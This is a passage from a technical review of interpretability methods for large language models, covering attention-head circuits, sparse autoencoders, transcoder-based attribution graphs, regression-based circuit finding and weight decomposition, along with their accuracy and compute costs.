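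Sharing keys and values in grouped attention gives researchers fewer of them to examine, which *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes as an advantage. But a shared value may serve several query heads with unrelated functions, so the nodes of a smaller circuit could be harder to explain. Grouped attention saves memory, but it is still unknown whether it makes circuits easier to understand.

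### From finding heads to explaining an algorithm

Since the Chinchilla study, few researchers have traced circuits of heads in models with more than 10 billion weights. The best example is *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Llama3-70B follows an abstract pattern. The model might see "dog, tree, dog" and "cup, road, cup", and then have to complete "lamp, fish". The words are arbitrary, so the model can't rely on their meanings.

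The circuit works in three stages. Heads in early layers convert each word into a role, such as "first word" or "second word", based on how the words in an example relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers predict the next role by continuing the pattern. Heads in later layers find the word with that role in the current example, which here is "lamp".

This is an account of an algorithm, and researchers can test its predictions. Wessel did so with Gemma 2-2B. Given only the unfinished line and no examples, the model followed the "dog, tree, dog" pattern 1% of the time. Copying the outputs of seven middle-stage and nine late-stage heads from a run with ten examples raised this to 56%, while copying the outputs of random heads had almost no effect. When the copied outputs came from examples of the pattern "dog, tree, tree", the model completed the same line with its second word instead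 of its first.

If the middle heads carry only the rule, it shouldn't matter which words the examples use. In Llama 3.1-8B, copying these heads' outputs from a run with entirely different words worked just as well, with 83% accuracy in both cases. In Gemma 2-2B, copying from a run with different words gave about two-thirds of the effect, and in Qwen 3-4B about half. So the heads in those two models seem to carry some information about particular words along with the rule, much as Chinchilla's heads mixed list position with the letters A to D.

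*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found heads of the first kind in transformers trained from scratch on a related task, so researchers may be able to study how these heads arise in much smaller models. But the explanation describes only whole heads, not how the weights inside an early head detect that two words are the same or what the MLP layers contribute.

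*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 learns from examples to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 becomes 7. The researchers found heads that appear to pass on the instruction "add one". They did not locate where the model carries it out, but suggest that later attention and MLP layers may do so, and left the MLP layers for future work.

Even locating heads requires good controls. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied why models from several families, including a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, change their answers when the prompt hints at a particular one. The families shared a small set of important heads in the middle and late layers. In one test, patching three heads thought to read the hint reversed 17 of 76 changed answers. But patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, so most of the effect was not specific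 to the chosen heads.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports the strictest test of what single heads do. It tested whether any one head in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights selects which computation the model performs. Removing such a head should disrupt the computation, and its activations should show which computation the prompt calls for. Restoring its output should repair the damage, and moving that output to another prompt should make the model perform the same computation there. No head passed all four tests, although the researchers ran the full transfer test on only about half of the combinations of model and task.

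One reason may be that a single head holds only part of the information. Wessel's results suggest this, because the rule transferred when several heads were patched together. A head may also do other things. If heads work this way, better methods for finding them won't be enough, and researchers will need units that correspond more closely to what the model represents, such as learned features.

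## Explaining large models with learned features, and what that costs

The main way to get better units than attention heads is to keep the efficient dense model unchanged and train a second network that rewrites its activations as features a person can read. Users still run the original model, so running it takes no more compute than before. Whoever trains the second network has to supply the extra compute, and the explanation is only as good as that network's imitation of the original.

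### Finding features in crowded activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats a list of activations as the sum of a few feature directions from a much longer list, which it has to learn. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into strengths $z$, one for each feature, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

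The function $\sigma$ sets weak readings to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty that grows with the number or strength of active features.

For example, suppose an SAE has learned all five feature directions in the toy networks' pentagon, which represents five features in two dimensions. The SAE leaves readings above 0.4 unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If one feature is active with value 1, only its own reading is kept, because its neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the decoder returns the original activations exactly. If the feature's value is 0.3 instead, every reading is set to zero and the SAE misses the feature.

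The SAE makes a worse error when two features that aren't neighbours both have value 1. Their sum has length 0.62 and points exactly along the absent feature between them, so the SAE activates that absent feature and still reconstructs the sum perfectly. Such collisions should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions, but the example shows why a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the features are right.

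By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs could extract features from models with billions of weights. In one of the largest early attempts, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the paper's finding that when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as it did after 10% of its training compute.

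That comparison makes the damage sound worse than it is. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a fairly small rise in loss was also equivalent to losing most of the training compute. But this damage came from replacing only one layer, and errors add up when every layer is an approximation.

### From features to a graph

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model but not how the model computes one from another. A transcoder comes closer because it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features. Each feature has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, so a researcher can take the dot product of one feature's write direction and a later feature's read direction to see how strongly the first drives the second.

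Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to imitate the MLP output there and at every later layer. If $a^{k}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$, the imitated MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}.$$

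Training minimises the error in all layers together, again with a penalty on active features. The researchers then explain an answer in five steps.

1. They substitute the transcoder's output for every MLP layer but keep the attention layers. The result is called a replacement model.
2. For one chosen prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns and normalization scales at the original model's values.
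3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. An edge's weight is the source's activation times the strength of the connection.
4. They remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. They group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

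Step 2 makes all the direct effects between features linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature (invented numbers), it contributes 2 to that feature's input. After step 2, the outputs match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but only because the researchers have added the errors back, so the match is not evidence that the features are a good explanation.

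The replacement model from step 1 is a better test because nothing corrects its errors. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement model using a transcoder with 10 million features gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. Agreement may well be lower for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the production model they also studied. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, even though its transcoder had more features (30 million).

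Pruning makes the explanation even less complete. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features rather than from errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes, small enough to take in at a glance, scored 0.58.

### What researchers found in a production model

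Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

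The researchers tested a prediction of the two-step account in Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then output "Sacramento".

The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes when writing couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some words.

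These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those graphs show only a small part of the mechanism. They warn against relying on the method for safety audits, since it could easily miss the computation that matters. If a developer used such graphs to help decide whether to release a model, finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence of safety.

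Other researchers can now use the method on open models. Anthropic supported the release of a circuit-tracing library, with examples on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. These open models are much smaller than the leading models, partly because transcoders are expensive to train.

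### What the explanation costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two open models. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures, assuming six operations per weight per training token and 16 bits per stored weight.

| | Tool for Gemma 2 2B | Tool for Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
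| Training operations | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | $6.9\times10^{21}$ |
| Hours on one H100 GPU | 210 | 3,844 |
| Weights in the tool (derived) | about 63 billion | about 380 billion |
| Storage (derived) | about 130 GB | about 770 GB |

The 9-billion-weight model fits in 18 GB, but the tool for explaining it is about 40 times as large because each feature needs separate weights for writing to every later layer.

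Training it still takes fairly little compute. The 3,844 GPU-hours amount to ten GPUs running for 16 days. The same compute would train the 9-billion-weight model itself on about 128 billion tokens, while developers train models of this size on trillions. It is also about a ninth of what Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B, the model with named concepts. Training a weight-sparse model of the same ability would take far more compute.

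Explaining the production model, Haiku, probably took far more compute. Anthropic trained Haiku's transcoder on about 16 billion tokens but hasn't disclosed the model's size. If each feature needed as many weights as in the Gemma 2 9B example, 30 million features would need 2.3 trillion weights, and training would take roughly 120,000 GPU-hours.

To stay compute-efficient, this approach also requires using the tool only occasionally. Running it in full takes about 40 times as many operations per token as running the 9-billion-weight model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that software could skip the writing weights of idle features, but it would still have to compute every feature's reading to determine which are idle. For a model with about 40 layers, the reading weights make up roughly a twentieth of the tool, or 18 billion weights. Monitoring every token of a deployed model this way would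 therefore about triple its compute, even with ideal software.

Analysts' time is harder to reduce. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained analyst can often spot a key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation takes additional time. Those times apply only when the method works. If failures took as long as successes, a success rate of one in four would mean four to eight hours per useful graph, though an analyst can presumably abandon a hopeless one early. Gao and colleagues spent a similar amount of time on each hand-drawn circuit in their weight-sparse models, but each of those circuits covered a whole task, while a graph covers one prompt.

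### Replacing interventions with regression

After learning a dictionary of features, researchers still have to find out which features affect which others. Testing every pair by intervention is impractical with tens of thousands of features per layer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CircuitLasso, which uses statistical relationships between features instead.

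They run the model on many texts and record the strengths of its features, $Z_i$ at an earlier point and $Z_j$ at a later one. They then find the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\lVert Z_j - A^{\top}Z_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1 .$$

This is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that makes most of them exactly zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge. The method needs one forward pass per text and no gradients from the language model.

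Yin and colleagues tested the accuracy of CircuitLasso and other methods on 17 small transformers whose true circuits are known, using neurons and other ordinary components as nodes. They counted the edges that each method missed or wrongly added. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors in 16 seconds per circuit, while the best gradient-based method they tested averaged 2.98 errors in 49 seconds. Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, so the edges it reports are comparatively reliable, at least in these artificial networks.

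CircuitLasso's main result on a large model, Gemma-2-9B, concerns features at a single layer, which is narrower than a circuit. The task was to predict a person's profession from a biography without relying on gender. The researchers used CircuitLasso to rank the layer's SAE features, picked out those related to gender by hand, removed them and retrained the classifier on the rest. The ranking took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, an intervention-based method. Accuracy after retraining was 96.9% with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT. A simple linear probe reached 95.0%, so the task didn't demand much from either method.

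The saving of 13 minutes excludes the time people spent interpreting features and the time needed to train the SAE. If a project had to train its own SAE, finding the edges faster would hardly reduce the total time.

Yin and colleagues traced features across layers only in GPT-2 small. Some edges made sense, such as one from "hunger" or "thirst" to "ate", but another linked "hunger" to words ending in "-self", which the researchers attribute to the two appearing together in the texts. Regression can't distinguish causal connections from coincidental ones. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can also contain recoverable features that no later layer uses. CircuitLasso is therefore a good way to choose which connections to test, but researchers still have to test them.

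### What the graphs leave out

Unexplained error is a particular problem for auditors because transcoders learn from ordinary text and do worst on strange prompts, which are the kind that people who attack models write. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with misspellings and scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

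The graphs also take attention patterns as given. When Haiku continues a passage about "Aunt Sally" by writing "Sally" after a later "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt", which is the core of the mechanism. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, a graph shows the letter B being copied from the option to the answer but not how the model determined that B was correct.

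Studies of attention heads are strong here. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, located the heads in Chinchilla that find the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. The obvious next step is to analyze heads and features together, and Draye and colleagues showed one way to make this easier by retraining GPT-2 so that far fewer heads carried the influence between features.

Some explanations depend on inactive features. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher has to explain why those features were inactive, but a standard graph includes only active ones. Comparing a prompt about a famous person with one about an invented person reveals the difference, but only if the researcher already suspects what to look for.

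A graph is valid for only one prompt, but the weights between features are the same for all prompts, so a researcher could in principle read general circuits from them. However, millions of features share one residual stream, and many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got around this for addition, which is easier to delimit than most behaviours, by keeping only features that were active on sums of two numbers up to 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

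The features depend on the dictionary. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several more specific features. Larger dictionaries split concepts further, while smaller ones leave more error. Features can also change from one training run to the next, which Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of SAEs. This is a serious problem for comparing models, because the number of features in a circuit depends as much on the dictionary as on the model. Grouping features by hand makes a graph readable, but the count then also depends on the analyst's judgement.

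Even a complete graph might describe the replacement model rather than the original. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match worsened with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. Still, the graphs predicted fairly well how much removing one feature would change another in the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72). That is good enough to suggest experiments, which is how the researchers use the graphs.

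### Taking the weights apart instead

Another reply to these objections is to break up the model's own weights instead of imitating the model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) outlines how this idea developed. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) represents a network as a sum of components, each as large as the network, and trains them so that only a few matter on any input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) uses much smaller components and learns to predict which ones matter on each input.

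The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD, builds on SPD. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and tracks the small remainder separately. Piece $c$ reads the activations along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The pieces must add up to the original weights, few of them should be necessary on any token, and the model should behave the same when an adversary removes any combination of the rest. In the 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 pieces were in use across 24 matrices, with 205 needed per token on average.

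VPD reduces several of the earlier problems. It treats attention matrices like any other matrix, and it found single pieces that span several heads. It also splits concepts less than transcoders do. Its pieces are parts of the real weights, so the researchers could edit them by hand to change how the model predicted emotions.

VPD still reconstructs the model poorly. When the model ran on only the pieces that VPD identified as necessary, it lost most of the benefit of its training compute. For the same number of active pieces, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, but that advantage disappeared when both used the same training objective.

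The bigger obstacle is scale. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes full decomposition of large models as compute-intensive and risky. Its method decomposes only the computation behind chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large piece. Extracting the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, took about 7% of the compute used for the published full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey also removed or rewired memorised sequences in a 12-layer model, with negligible effects on other text. An auditor who cares about one behaviour might accept learning nothing about the rest of the model.

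In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a method called ASPD to Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. ASPD ties each piece of a weight matrix to a learned feature and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final predictions. To test whether the pieces were meaningful, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five passages, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. It succeeded 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, where guessing would give 20%. Removing ASPD's pieces from the weights also affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, while removing VPD's pieces affected it no more selectively than removing random ones.

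This progress has two major limitations. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. That requirement was the main reason to believe the pieces matched the model's real mechanisms. In Qwen-3-8B, they also decomposed only one attention matrix out of the model's hundreds of matrices.

GPT-2 small was the only model in which they decomposed every attention and MLP matrix, splitting 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. In that model, they traced the indirect object identification circuit to parts of individual heads. Deleting one pair of pieces largely stopped a head from attending to the repeated name, a step that earlier studies could attribute only to the whole head. Some pieces were still too coarse. For example, one responded to any token after a name, but the circuit depends on the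 token after a particular name.
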